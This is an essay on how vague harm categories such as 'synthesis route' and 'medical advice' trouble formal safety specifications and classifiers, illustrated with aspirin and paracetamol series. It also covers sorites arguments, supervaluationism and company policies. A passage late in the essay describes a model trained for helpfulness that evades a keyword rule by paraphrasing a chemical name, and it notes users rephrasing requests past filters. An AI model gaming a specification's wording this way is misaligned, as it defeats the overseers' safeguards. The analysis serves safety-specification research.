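# Vagueness and borderline cases in harm categories for AI-generated text

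## What vagueness is and why it troubles a formal specification

A word or category is vague if some cases remain undecided even for a person who knows all the facts. "Tall" is the usual example. Some men are tall and some are not, but neither answer is clearly right for a man of 1.8 metres, however carefully anyone measures him. Philosophers call these undecided cases borderline cases, and a term that has them a vague predicate. Most everyday words are vague, including "heap", "bald" and "old", and people manage with them because conversations seldom depend on a borderline case.

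The terms that developers use to restrict AI-generated text are mostly vague too. A company that runs a language model, a program that generates text, usually has a policy on the kinds of text the model should not produce. Each such kind is a harm category. Examples are "synthesis route", a description of how to make a chemical compound, and "medical advice". Each has obvious members and obvious non-members but no exact boundary. A human moderator can work with such categories. Proving mathematically that a model stays out of one is harder, because a proof has to start from an exact statement of what it rules out.

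### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a plan for proofs of this kind. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, since testers may miss a serious failure. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which its developers evaluated for months. Users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

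Their alternative has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a reliable bound on the probability that it does not. Either result holds only relative to the world model. Formally, the specification is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in some permissible set.

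Specifications come in many strengths, and Dalrymple and colleagues place them on a scale according to how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety.
- Level 2: the specification is in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
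- Level 4: the specification is in logic at the top level but relies on neural networks, whose workings nobody has interpreted, to pick out certain human concepts.
- Level 5: an AI system composes the specification from parts, and humans audit every part.
- Level 6: people write comprehensive formal specifications by hand, with great effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

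The effect of a vague category depends on the level of this scale. At levels 1 and 2, a human or AI judge gives each text a verdict, and nobody has to write down the rule behind the verdicts. A level 3 specification can avoid vagueness by using properties that already have a sharp boundary. For example, one of the paper's near-term goals is a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and a password either matches or does not. At level 4, a neural network has to serve as the definition of "synthesis route", and it will return some output for every text, including texts that competent chemists cannot classify. At levels 5 and 6, people must audit or write the definition itself, which makes the lack of a sharp boundary hard to overlook.

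Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They note that "harm" is a vague predicate, in the sense that people dispute whether someone has come to harm in edge cases. They give this point a single sentence, as one of several obstacles. Another is that the harmfulness of advice depends on what happens after somebody follows it, so the specification needs a detailed world model. A ban on synthesis routes seems easier to specify in this respect, because whether a text is a synthesis route depends only on the text, but "synthesis route" is also vague.

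### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

Moderators may disagree about a text because a word in the policy is vague, that is, it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. They may also disagree because they lack a fact or because the word has several meanings.

Ignorance is the simplest source of doubt to deal with. Suppose a policy bans recipes for compounds on a government control list, and a moderator does not know whether a certain compound is on the list. The moderator can resolve the doubt by looking it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls this a relative borderline case, in which the question is clear and only the means of answering it are incomplete. In an absolute borderline case, no possible inquiry would settle the matter. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) gives the standard example of a speaker who knows exactly how tall Gloria is but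 is still unsure whether she counts as tall.

The word "harmful" is ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses it as an example of a term with several distinct meanings, including physical, emotional and reputational harm. A scathing restaurant review damages the owner's reputation but injures nobody physically, so it is unclear whether a policy against "harmful" text covers it. The policy writer can settle the case by saying which of these kinds of harm the policy covers.

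Suppose the policy now names only emotional harm, and a blunt message tells an amateur novelist that the book is bad. The moderator knows what the message said, how the novelist felt and for how long, but still can't tell whether this was emotional harm or just an unpleasant afternoon. No missing fact would settle the question, and there is no second meaning to rule out. This is vagueness, and as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, it persists after someone has fixed the sense of the word. They mostly treat vagueness and ambiguity together, which suits their subject, the social downsides of letting language models settle contested terms. The difference matters more for a formal specification, because an author can remove an ambiguity by adding a word but cannot remove vagueness so easily.

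Philosophers dispute whether vagueness is distinct from ambiguity and from ignorance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings lie very close together. For example, "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are neighbouring interpretations of "tall", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Philosophers known as epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and that "tall" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover. Charles Sanders Peirce had already rejected that diagnosis in a 1902 dictionary entry, where he traced the uncertainty to the speaker's "habits of language" rather than to anything the interpreter fails to know. Whichever view is right, a moderator cannot settle a borderline case by looking something up or by choosing among the word's familiar senses.

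### Eleven texts about aspirin

The texts below illustrate the problem with a harmless example, aspirin, which students commonly make in chemistry classes. Each text adds one detail to the one before it.

| Text | Detail added | Counts as a synthesis route if the line is at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aspirin is a drug. | no acceptable line |
| 1 | Its chemical name is acetylsalicylic acid. | no acceptable line |
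| 2 | Manufacturers make it by a chemical reaction and do not extract it from a plant. | no acceptable line |
| 3 | The starting material is salicylic acid. | no acceptable line |
| 4 | The salicylic acid reacts with acetic anhydride. | 4 |
| 5 | A few drops of a strong acid speed up the reaction. | 4 or 5 |
| 6 | The order of work: mix, warm, then cool until crystals form. | 4, 5 or 6 |
| 7 | The amount of each ingredient. | 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
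| 8 | The temperature and the heating time. | 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
| 9 | How to filter and wash the crystals. | 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
| 10 | How to purify the crystals and check their melting point, which completes the student procedure. | 4, 5, 6 or 7 |

Text 0 is plainly not a synthesis route and text 10 plainly is, but the category could defensibly begin at any of four texts in between. Text 4 is the first to name both main ingredients, and a trained chemist could work out the rest. Text 5 completes the list of ingredients. Text 6 is the first that reads as a procedure, because it puts the steps in order. Text 7 gives amounts, so a beginner could attempt the preparation.

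Each answer is an acceptable sharpening of "synthesis route", meaning an acceptable way to make the vague term exact. Lines at text 1 and text 10 would be unacceptable, because the first would count a chemical name as a synthesis route and the second would exclude a nearly complete procedure. Texts 0 to 3 fall outside the category on all four sharpenings and are clear non-instances, while texts 7 to 10 fall inside on all four and are clear instances. Texts 4, 5 and 6 are borderline because some sharpenings include them and others do not.

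The example is simpler than any real category. A real term would have far more than four sharpenings, and the edge of its borderline zone would itself be unclear instead of falling exactly at text 4. This unclarity about the edge is called higher-order vagueness.

### The sorites argument

A sequence like this one is a sorites series, after the Greek word *soros*, a heap. Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the original puzzle, which asks how many grains of wheat make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives three conditions for an argument of this type. The cases must lie in order along a dimension that decides whether the term applies, which here is the amount of practical detail. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly. And the term, or its negation, must be true of the first case and false of the last. With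 the aspirin texts the argument has eleven premises:

1. Text 0 is not a synthesis route.
2. If text 0 is not a synthesis route, then text 1 is not.
3. If text 1 is not a synthesis route, then text 2 is not.
4. If text 2 is not, then text 3 is not.
5. If text 3 is not, then text 4 is not.
6. If text 4 is not, then text 5 is not.
7. If text 5 is not, then text 6 is not.
8. If text 6 is not, then text 7 is not.
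9. If text 7 is not, then text 8 is not.
10. If text 8 is not, then text 9 is not.
11. If text 9 is not, then text 10 is not.

Therefore text 10, the full laboratory procedure, is not a synthesis route.

Nobody would deny premise 1. The other ten rest on what philosophers call tolerance, the principle that a small enough change never affects whether a vague term applies. The argument uses only one rule, *modus ponens*, which lets us conclude "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Applying it ten times leads to the false conclusion that text 10 is not a synthesis route. The argument also works in reverse: if text 10 is a synthesis route and removing one detail never changes that, then "aspirin is a drug" is a synthesis route too.

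Adding a detail such as the amounts may matter much more than adding a grain of wheat. But an opponent can split any step into smaller ones, adding the amounts one ingredient or one word at a time, until no single step looks decisive.

Each of the four sharpenings makes exactly one premise false, but no premise is false under all four. If the line is at text 4, premise 5 is false and the other ten are true. If the line is at text 5, 6 or 7, the false premise is 6, 7 or 8 respectively.

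In classical logic, if text 0 is outside the category and text 10 is inside, some text must be the last one outside, and the next must be inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, competent users of a vague word apparently both must and must not draw a line in such a series. In a version of this problem called the forced march, a speaker has to classify the cases one after another, as a moderator does when labelling texts 0 to 10 in turn. The label has to change at some point, and the moderator will have no good reason for changing it there rather than one text earlier.

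### Why a proof needs a yes or a no

A verifier cannot shrug at text 5. The reason is easiest to see in a working example. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, built a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt has some desired property. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, each with a known probability, so its possible responses form a branching tree. At each step BEAVER takes the most probable branch that it has not yet resolved. If the branch is an unfinished response, BEAVER extends it by every possible next token. If the branch is a finished response, BEAVER passes it to an oracle, a fixed procedure that returns "satisfies" or "violates" for every complete response. The quantity it is after is

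P = Σ μ(s) · 1[s satisfies the property],

where μ(s) is the probability of response s and the last factor is 1 if the oracle accepts s and 0 if it does not. The lower bound on P is the total probability of the responses that the oracle has accepted so far, and the upper bound adds everything still unresolved. More computation brings the two bounds together.

Suppose someone asks a model how to make aspirin, and it replies with text 2 with probability 0.6, text 5 with probability 0.3 and text 9 with probability 0.1. The desired property is that the reply is not a synthesis route. Text 2 adds 0.6 to P and text 9 adds nothing. Text 5 counts as a synthesis route if the line is at 4 or 5, which makes P 0.6. If the line is at 6 or 7, it does not count as one, and P is 0.9. If the developer calls a prompt safe when P is at least 0.8, the same model passes on two sharpenings and fails on the other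 two. Unlike the gap between BEAVER's bounds, this gap would not narrow with further computation, because the verifier has already examined every possible response.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested their method on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language, using five models with publicly available weights. It certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a verifier based on sampling. The researchers write that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to fix an oracle, such as a simple text match or a trained classifier, and the guarantee is relative to that choice. A certificate about toxic language therefore applies only to one classifier's output. The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish whether that classifier's boundary for toxic language is in the right place.

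Specifications across the field require the same yes-or-no answer. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), a paper on safety training, represents compliance with a set of safety specifications as a function that returns 1 for a safe answer and 0 for any other. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows a specification to return any number between 0 and 1, but that number must still fall inside or outside the permissible set.

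Translating ordinary language into a formal specification is hard, but better tools would not solve the whole problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck, though it rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low. On one planning benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations that language models made from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Scoring translations as right or wrong presupposes that a right translation exists. For "synthesis route", at least four formal definitions fit the ordinary meaning equally well and disagree about texts 4 to 6, so even a perfect translator would have to choose among them.

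### A second series: medical advice

The aspirin texts vary along one dimension, the amount of practical detail. Many harm categories are less orderly. A shorter series for "medical advice" concerns the painkiller paracetamol, and the texts answer a user who has mentioned their body weight:

- M0: Paracetamol relieves pain and fever.
- M1 adds the usual adult dose, as printed on the packet.
- M2 adds that people who weigh very little often need a lower dose.
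- M3 adds that, at the weight the user has mentioned, the lower dose would normally apply.
- M4 adds a recommendation that this user take one stated dose tonight.

M0 and M1 are general drug information, and M4 is medical advice to one patient. M2 and M3 are borderline. The steps are coarser than in the aspirin series, and the texts change in two ways at once, becoming more exact about the dose and more closely tied to one person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multidimensional vagueness, in which people may differ over which features matter, how much weight each deserves, and where to put the cut-off. Two moderators who disagree about M2 may therefore be judging different features of it.

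### Five positions

There are five main ways for the author of a specification to respond.

- Stipulate a line, at text 5 for instance, and treat it as the definition from then on; the "conservative" safety predicates that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, which are sufficient for safety without being necessary, are one way to choose it.
- Keep all four sharpenings and require that the model's output be safe on every one of them, which excludes texts 4 to 10.
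- Give up the assumption that "text 5 is a synthesis route" must be simply true or false, and assign it a degree of truth between 0 and 1.
- Keep true and false, and attach to each text a probability that it belongs to the category.
- Leave the term open, as legislators often do, and have someone with the authority to interpret it decide the borderline texts as they come up.

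## Drawing a sharp line by stipulation

The most direct response to a vague category is to replace it with an exact one. A specification could state that, for the purposes of the proof, a text about making aspirin counts as a synthesis route if it contains at least as much detail as text 5. Chemists may go on using the term loosely. The verifier now has a yes-or-no answer for every text in the series, and the sorites argument fails at premise 6.

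Lawmakers often draw sharp lines by stipulation. A voting age of 18 gives officials a rule they can apply in the same way to everyone, and gives objectors a definite number to dispute, even though people don't acquire political judgement overnight. A formal guarantee needs these advantages even more. Two verifiers that start from the same exact definition should not contradict each other about the same model, and an outsider can check the definition without guessing how somebody at the company would have judged a hard case. Some of the goals that Dalrymple and colleagues propose already have this form. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which replaces a vague word such as "dangerous" with a list.

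### A line to discover or a line to create

Epistemicists hold that "synthesis route" already has an exact boundary, although nobody can locate it. Someone who stipulates a line makes no claim about whether the term had an exact boundary before.

Timothy Williamson gave epistemicism its best-known defence in *Vagueness* (1994). One of his arguments concerns anyone who says that the sentence "text 5 is a synthesis route" is neither true nor false. Saying that it is not true seems to commit them to saying that text 5 is not a synthesis route, and saying that it is not false seems to commit them to denying this, which is a contradiction. Williamson prefers to keep classical logic and accept that one of the ten conditional premises is false.

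He also explains why nobody could find out where the line is. Its position depends on how a great many people use the term, in ways too complicated to trace. Suppose the line is at text 5. If people had used the term slightly differently, it would have been at text 6, and a chemist who now says "text 5" would still have said "text 5". The chemist is therefore right only by luck and doesn't know where the line is. Many philosophers still find it hard to believe that anything as loose as ordinary usage could put the line at text 5 rather than text 6.

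The two views differ on what counts as a mistake when writing a specification. If epistemicism is true and the hidden line is at text 6, an author who reports it as text 5 has got the ordinary term slightly wrong and will never find out. An author who stipulates text 5 has introduced a technical term with the same name as the ordinary one. That author can choose a bad line but cannot misreport a boundary. Epistemicism doesn't help with the choice, but it does give a reason for caution, because a ban that starts at text 4 covers everything beyond the true line, whichever of the four candidates that is.

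### Conservative predicates

A ban of this kind is what Dalrymple and colleagues call a conservative safety predicate, one that aims to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. If S is the set of acceptable outputs and C is the set that the specification permits, C should be a subset of S (C ⊆ S), but it leaves out some acceptable outputs. Their examples concern whole systems. One is a requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, which many harmless systems would fail to meet.

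In the aspirin series, the conservative choice is to forbid everything from text 4 onwards. A proof that the model produces only texts 0 to 3 also proves that it produces no synthesis route, on any acceptable understanding of the term. The drawback is that this also forbids the borderline texts 4, 5 and 6.

In the earlier certificate example, the line was at text 4, and the prompt failed because the model's answer was acceptable with a probability of only 0.6, short of the 0.8 the developer required. If the developer retrains the model to give text 3 instead of text 5, the probability rises to 0.9 and the prompt passes, without anyone having decided whether text 5 was a synthesis route. The user who would have received a full list of ingredients now learns only the starting material.

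Dalrymple and colleagues also mention predicates that make a system safer without ensuring it is safe. A line at text 7 would be one of these. It blocks every text a beginner could follow, but on three of the four sharpenings it lets some synthesis routes through.

A line at text 4 is conservative only if nobody could reasonably start the category earlier. With a real category, an author can't be certain of this, because the edge of the borderline zone is itself unclear. A worried author can move the line back to text 3, but the category will then include a fact that any encyclopedia contains.

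### What a published constitution makes exact

Companies that restrict text about chemistry have to write down their definitions, and one published definition is partly exact and partly vague. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that the AI company Anthropic trained to detect text about chemical weapons. The training examples were generated from a "constitution", two plain-English lists of harmful and harmless content. The harmful list covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It also covers ways around the controls on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2.

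The schedules are a good stipulation because governments agreed on them, anyone can read them, and a chemical is either listed or not. They also settle the status of many texts at once. Aspirin is on neither schedule, so all eleven aspirin texts fall outside the category, including the complete procedure.

The activity terms are less exact. The examples of "production" follow an "e.g.", so the list is open-ended, while the harmless list includes "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". Suppose a company wrote the same two lists for aspirin. Text 2 (manufacturers make the drug by a chemical reaction) is about production but is also very basic, so both lists seem to cover it. Text 5 is also about production, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a bare list of ingredients is still very basic. The new terms therefore leave the old borderline cases unresolved.

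Some vagueness also remains on the chemical side, because the examples of acquisition include making precursors, which are chemicals used to make other chemicals. Salicylic acid is a precursor of aspirin, but chemists make salicylic acid from other chemicals, and there is no obvious point at which to stop counting chemicals as precursors.

Sharma and colleagues had trouble with the same boundary when they graded model outputs. Their scoring guides sometimes failed to separate general information from specific, actionable content. The finished classifier gives a definite answer for every text only because it compares a score with a threshold. Treaty negotiators chose the exact part of the category, while training set the rest of the boundary without anyone writing it down.

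There is some evidence that loose definitions also make detection harder. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested small detectors that read a model's internal activity while it writes. Their method did best on biology and chemistry but slightly worse than the best alternative on a general category of "high-stakes" conversations. They partly blame "broad, loosely specified constitutions without expert validation". But the general conversations were also shorter, at roughly 300 tokens against 3,000, so it is hard to tell how much the definitions contributed.

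*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly available classifier from the company Astroware AI, extends the constitutional approach to 29 harmful policies. The classifier examines users' requests, not the model's replies. For each harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different intent. For example, questions about committing arson are paired with questions about fire investigation. "Regulated professional advice" is one of the harmful policies, but general medical information is classed as harmless.

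Such pairs teach a classifier not to react to words alone. They also supply clear cases on each side, but they don't fix where between those cases the category begins. A student who asks for the aspirin texts has the same intent from text 0 to text 10, and only the amount of detail changes, so a pair that differs in intent doesn't help place text 5. The developers did limit detail by requiring the harmless counterparts to contain nothing operational, but "operational" is about as vague as "production".

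A written constitution also changes how the people who use it treat disagreement. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 cases in which its classifier's verdict differed from the label in a public benchmark, using its own constitution as the standard. It attributes 731 of these to wrong labels and 648 to classifier errors, and calls only 41 controversial. One of the labels it counts as wrong marked a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. The annotator may have made a mistake, or may have drawn the line somewhere else.

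### Medical advice in a company policy and in law

There is no treaty schedule for "medical advice" that a company or legislature could borrow. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The wording has changed more than once. In October 2025, the phrase continued "such as legal or medical advice", according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. A developer's forum post, *API usage policy*, quotes another version, which restricted tailored "medical/health" advice without review by a qualified professional. The current sentence no longer names medicine, but OpenAI separately requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes medical actions.

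California's legislature has defined a related term, "clinical decision support systems". Two state laws regulating these systems take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, an October 2026 commentary by the law firm Reed Smith. The term covers AI systems whose output, such as a prediction or a recommendation, "aids clinical decision-making" about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The definition excludes appointment booking and payment processing where they need no professional licence.

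The table applies both definitions to the paracetamol series.

| Text | OpenAI's policy | California's definition |
|---|---|---|
| M0: what paracetamol does | outside | outside |
| M1: the usual adult dose | outside | probably outside |
| M2: very light people often need less | unclear whether this is tailored | unclear whether this aids a clinical decision |
| M3: the lower dose applies at this user's weight | tailored, but unclear whether it requires a licence | inside if a clinician is deciding, unclear if only the user is |
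| M4: take this dose tonight | as for M3 | as for M3 |

M2 is worded as a general fact, but the user has just mentioned their weight, so in context it comes close to personal advice. M4 is clearly medical advice in the ordinary sense, but it may not be advice "that requires a license", because people tell their friends to take a couple of paracetamol without obviously practising medicine. The California definition depends on who is deciding. Reed Smith describes these systems as ones that alert clinicians on the basis of a patient's health record. On that reading, M4 falls within the definition if a nurse reads it on a ward but not if a patient reads it at home.

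OpenAI's wording leaves the difficult part of the question to licensing law, which is also inexact. A New York bill takes the same approach. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor threatening AI providers* reports that the bill would make a chatbot's owner liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if a person gave it. The bill had not passed when it went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Pennsylvania has sued under its existing Medical Practice Act, alleging that one chatbot falsely claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number, according to Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim*. A false credential is a comparatively easy case, so a ruling on it could leave M3 as unclear as before.

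An exact replacement is easy to invent. A specification could define medical advice as any text in which a number comes directly before "mg". A simple program can check this, and the rule gives a definite answer for all five texts. If the texts state their doses in milligrams, the rule forbids M1, which only repeats what is on the packet. It also permits "take two tablets tonight".

### Objections and replies

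No difference between texts 3 and 4 makes only text 4 a synthesis route, so a user who can have one but not the other can fairly complain that the line is arbitrary. The author can reply that only its exact position is arbitrary. A line at text 1 or text 10 would clearly be wrong, and considerations such as how much harm an error would do and how easy the rule is to state and check can favor one position over another between texts 4 and 7.

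I think this is a good defence of the rule, but the rule is still a stipulation, not a discovery about synthesis routes. An accurate certificate would include the definition alongside the claim that the model stays below the line at text 4. The certificate would lapse when the author redraws the line, so a proof about OpenAI's October 2025 wording would not carry over to the November 2026 wording.

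Another complaint is that sharp lines forbid useful text. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* makes this complaint about the New York bill. The bill's stated target is chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, but its operative provision imposes liability even if the chatbot never claims to hold a licence. A conservative predicate is designed to overreach in this way. The usual reply is to use one only where the stakes justify it, and the published constitutions do vary in this respect. *HaloGuard 1.0* assigns its policies to risk tiers, and permits a narrower range of neighbouring content for chemical weapons than for drugs and fraud. A ban on text 4 would inconvenience chemistry students, but few people have a legitimate need for its equivalent about a nerve agent. How to weigh forbidding useful text against permitting harmful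 text is a question about thresholds.

The hardest objection is that a system may optimise against the exact definition. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a concept such as harm, may track the concept well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a specification defines a synthesis route for aspirin as any text that names both salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. On ordinary chemistry texts, the rule agrees well with a line at text 4. Now suppose a developer trains a model to be as helpful as possible within the rule. Users who ask how to make aspirin prefer detailed answers, so training will favour a reply that gives the whole procedure but describes the second ingredient as the anhydride of the acid in vinegar. That reply satisfies the specification because it never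 names acetic anhydride, but a chemist could still work from it.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by requiring that a system be able, at least in principle, to satisfy its specification completely. When a reward has no upper limit, a model can always gain more by stretching the proxy, but it fully satisfies a yes-or-no rule once it answers with text 3. This relieves the pressure from the specification itself, but training for helpfulness and users who rephrase a question until something works still push a chatbot towards text that the rule only just allows.

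If a predicate is sufficient for safety, every text it permits is acceptable, so no amount of optimisation can find a permitted text that is not. The vinegar reply was possible because the two-name rule was not sufficient, although it looked so on the eleven texts in the series. The author therefore has to show that the rule holds for every text the model could produce, including texts that no person would normally write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ, which might reveal the vinegar reply before a user finds it. An author could also avoid searching for such cases by permitting only sentences from an approved list. That rule would be exact, and it would be sufficient if someone had checked the list and every combination of its sentences. However, a model following it could tell a student little more about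 aspirin than the leaflet in the packet does.

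## Requiring safety on every acceptable reading

An author who stipulates a line has to pick one of the four sharpenings of "synthesis route" and defend the choice. Another option is to keep all four and act only where they agree. Text 2 falls outside the category under all four, so a company can release it without choosing among them. This approach comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness.

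### Truth on every sharpening

The best-known statement of the theory is Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). A vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening ("supertrue"), false if it is false on every acceptable sharpening ("superfalse"), and neither if it is true on some and false on others. "Text 9 is a synthesis route" is supertrue, and "text 2 is a synthesis route" is superfalse. "Text 5 is a synthesis route" is neither, because it is true if the line is at 4 or 5 and false if the line is at 6 or 7. Rosanna Keefe later defended the theory at length in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000).

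Fine objects to the simpler approach of just adding "undecided" as a third truth value. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing is both, but "the blob is pink and small" is undecided. Both sentences join two undecided parts, so any rule that uses only the values of the parts must give both sentences the same value. Using sharpenings avoids this problem, because no acceptable sharpening makes the blob both pink and red.

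Fine calls such links between borderline sentences penumbral connections, and the aspirin texts have them too. Text 5 contains everything in text 4 and one more detail, so every acceptable sharpening that counts text 4 as a synthesis route also counts text 5 as one. "If text 4 is a synthesis route, then so is text 5" is therefore supertrue, although each half of it is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

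Supervaluationism also keeps the theorems of classical logic. On any single sharpening, every sentence is true or false, so whatever classical logic proves is true on every sharpening. "Text 5 either is a synthesis route or is not" is supertrue even though neither half is supertrue. Fine has since proposed a different theory, in *The Possibility of Vagueness* (2017), but the 1975 account is the one that translates directly into a safety rule.

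### The answer to the sorites argument

Each sharpening makes exactly one of the eleven premises in the sorites argument false, and a different one each time. No premise is therefore superfalse, which explains why nobody can point to the faulty step. But every sharpening makes some premise false, so "at least one premise is false" is supertrue, and the argument does not establish its conclusion. Modus ponens remains valid, because if "A" and "if A, then B" are both true on every sharpening, then B is too.

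Critics object that this answer asserts a cut-off without locating one. Supervaluationists have to accept that some text in the series is the last one that is not a synthesis route, because that is true wherever the line goes. But they also say that no text is definitely the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a worry about "ontological honesty", because supervaluationists assert that a boundary exists and then add that they did not really mean a sharp one.

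Fine replies that having a last text on each sharpening does not make the term precise, because the last text differs between sharpenings. Similarly, "text 5 either is a synthesis route or is not" is true on every sharpening because the first half is true on some and the second half is true on the rest. He also suspects that people resist the claim that there is a last text because any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, but cut-offs can look arbitrary without a vague term. For example, there is a maximum number of straws that a camel's back can bear, and that number looks arbitrary too.

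The reply explains why the claim sounds wrong, but "some text is the last" still means less than it normally would. This matters little for a specification, because a verifier needs a verdict on each text the model might produce and never has to use the claim that a last text exists.

Williamson's argument against sentences that are neither true nor false applies to supervaluationism too. To escape it, a supervaluationist has to deny that a sentence is supertrue exactly when things are as it says, and also has to deny that whatever is not true is false. The second denial matters for a filter that blocks a text only when "this is a synthesis route" is supertrue. Such a filter will release texts 4, 5 and 6, even though the sentence is not definitely false of them.

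### The safety rule

The cautious rule is to release a text only if "this is not a synthesis route" is supertrue. Let S be the set of acceptable sharpenings, and let F(s) be the set of texts that are synthesis routes under sharpening s. The rule forbids the union of the sets F(s) for all s in S, which contains every text that is a synthesis route under at least one acceptable sharpening.

In the aspirin series these sets are nested, because every text that counts as a synthesis route with the line at 7 also counts with the line at 6, and so on down to 4. The union of nested sets is the largest of them, so the rule forbids texts 4 to 10, the same texts that the conservative line at text 4 forbids.

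The justification differs. An author who stipulates a line at 4 has to tell a student that text 4 is a synthesis route for the purposes of the policy, while one who follows the every-reading rule can say that text 4 may fairly count as one, which is true in the ordinary sense of the words. The rule also makes it predictable how a dispute over definitions will affect the result. Adding a more lenient sharpening to S changes nothing, while adding a stricter one, at text 3 for example, forbids more. Whoever decides which sharpenings are acceptable therefore has considerable power over the result.

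The sharpenings are nested only because each aspirin text contains the one before it. Other texts can be detailed in one respect and silent in another. Suppose one chemist calls a text a synthesis route if it lists all the steps, and another does so if it gives the quantities. Both definitions are defensible, and they give these results:

| Text | Listing all the steps is what counts | Giving the quantities is what counts | Every-reading rule |
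|---|---|---|---|
| Neither steps nor quantities | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| All the steps, no quantities | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Quantities, no steps | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| All the steps and the quantities | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

In this case, the rule is stricter than either chemist's definition alone. It forbids a list of ingredients and quantities with no steps, which the first chemist would release, and a sequence of steps with no quantities, which the second would release. It amounts to the definition "all the steps or the quantities", which neither chemist proposed and both might reject. Each additional feature that someone can defensibly emphasise adds another group of forbidden texts.

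The every-reading rule is likely to overblock more for "medical advice" than for "synthesis route". On one reading, text might count as medical advice if it concerns a particular person, and on another, if it recommends doing something. "At your weight, the dose matters more than usual" is personal but recommends nothing. "Adults with a fever should rest and drink plenty" recommends something, but to nobody in particular. The rule blocks both because each counts as medical advice on one of the readings.

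Sharpenings that are not nested also complicate a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a model answers a question about aspirin with text 3 with probability 0.7, with the steps alone with probability 0.15 and with the quantities alone with probability 0.15. On either chemist's definition the reply is acceptable with probability 0.85, so the model meets a requirement of 0.8 twice over. But the probability that the reply is acceptable to both chemists is only 0.7, which fails. The author has to state which guarantee is meant: that the model passes on each sharpening, or that its reply is probably safe on all of them at once. With nested sharpenings the two guarantees always agree, because the strictest line determines both. (Giving the sharpenings weights, instead of requiring safety on all of them, is a way of treating category membership as a probability.)

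### Partial models in formal methods

Engineers met the same logical structure when they began to verify unfinished designs. In model checking, a program examines the states a system can reach and reports whether the system satisfies a requirement. An unfinished design leaves some facts about those states open.

Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018), in *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, describe a vacuum-cleaner robot that can be off, idle, moving or cleaning. The designer has not yet decided whether the robot draws in dust while it is moving. Either way, the robot meets the requirement that it be switched on before it moves, and violates the requirement that it draw in dust whenever it is on and stationary, since it can sit idle. Whether it meets the requirement to draw in dust only at the cleaning site depends on the open decision, so their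 tool reports that this requirement possibly holds.

There are two ways to compute such answers. The simpler one adds the value "unknown" to the usual rules of logic, ranked between false and true. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, and "A or B" takes the higher. The negation of an unknown statement is unknown. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Generalized Model Checking*, point out that this method returns "unknown" more often than it should. If p is unknown, the method also returns "unknown" for "p or not p", which is true however the designer fills the gap.

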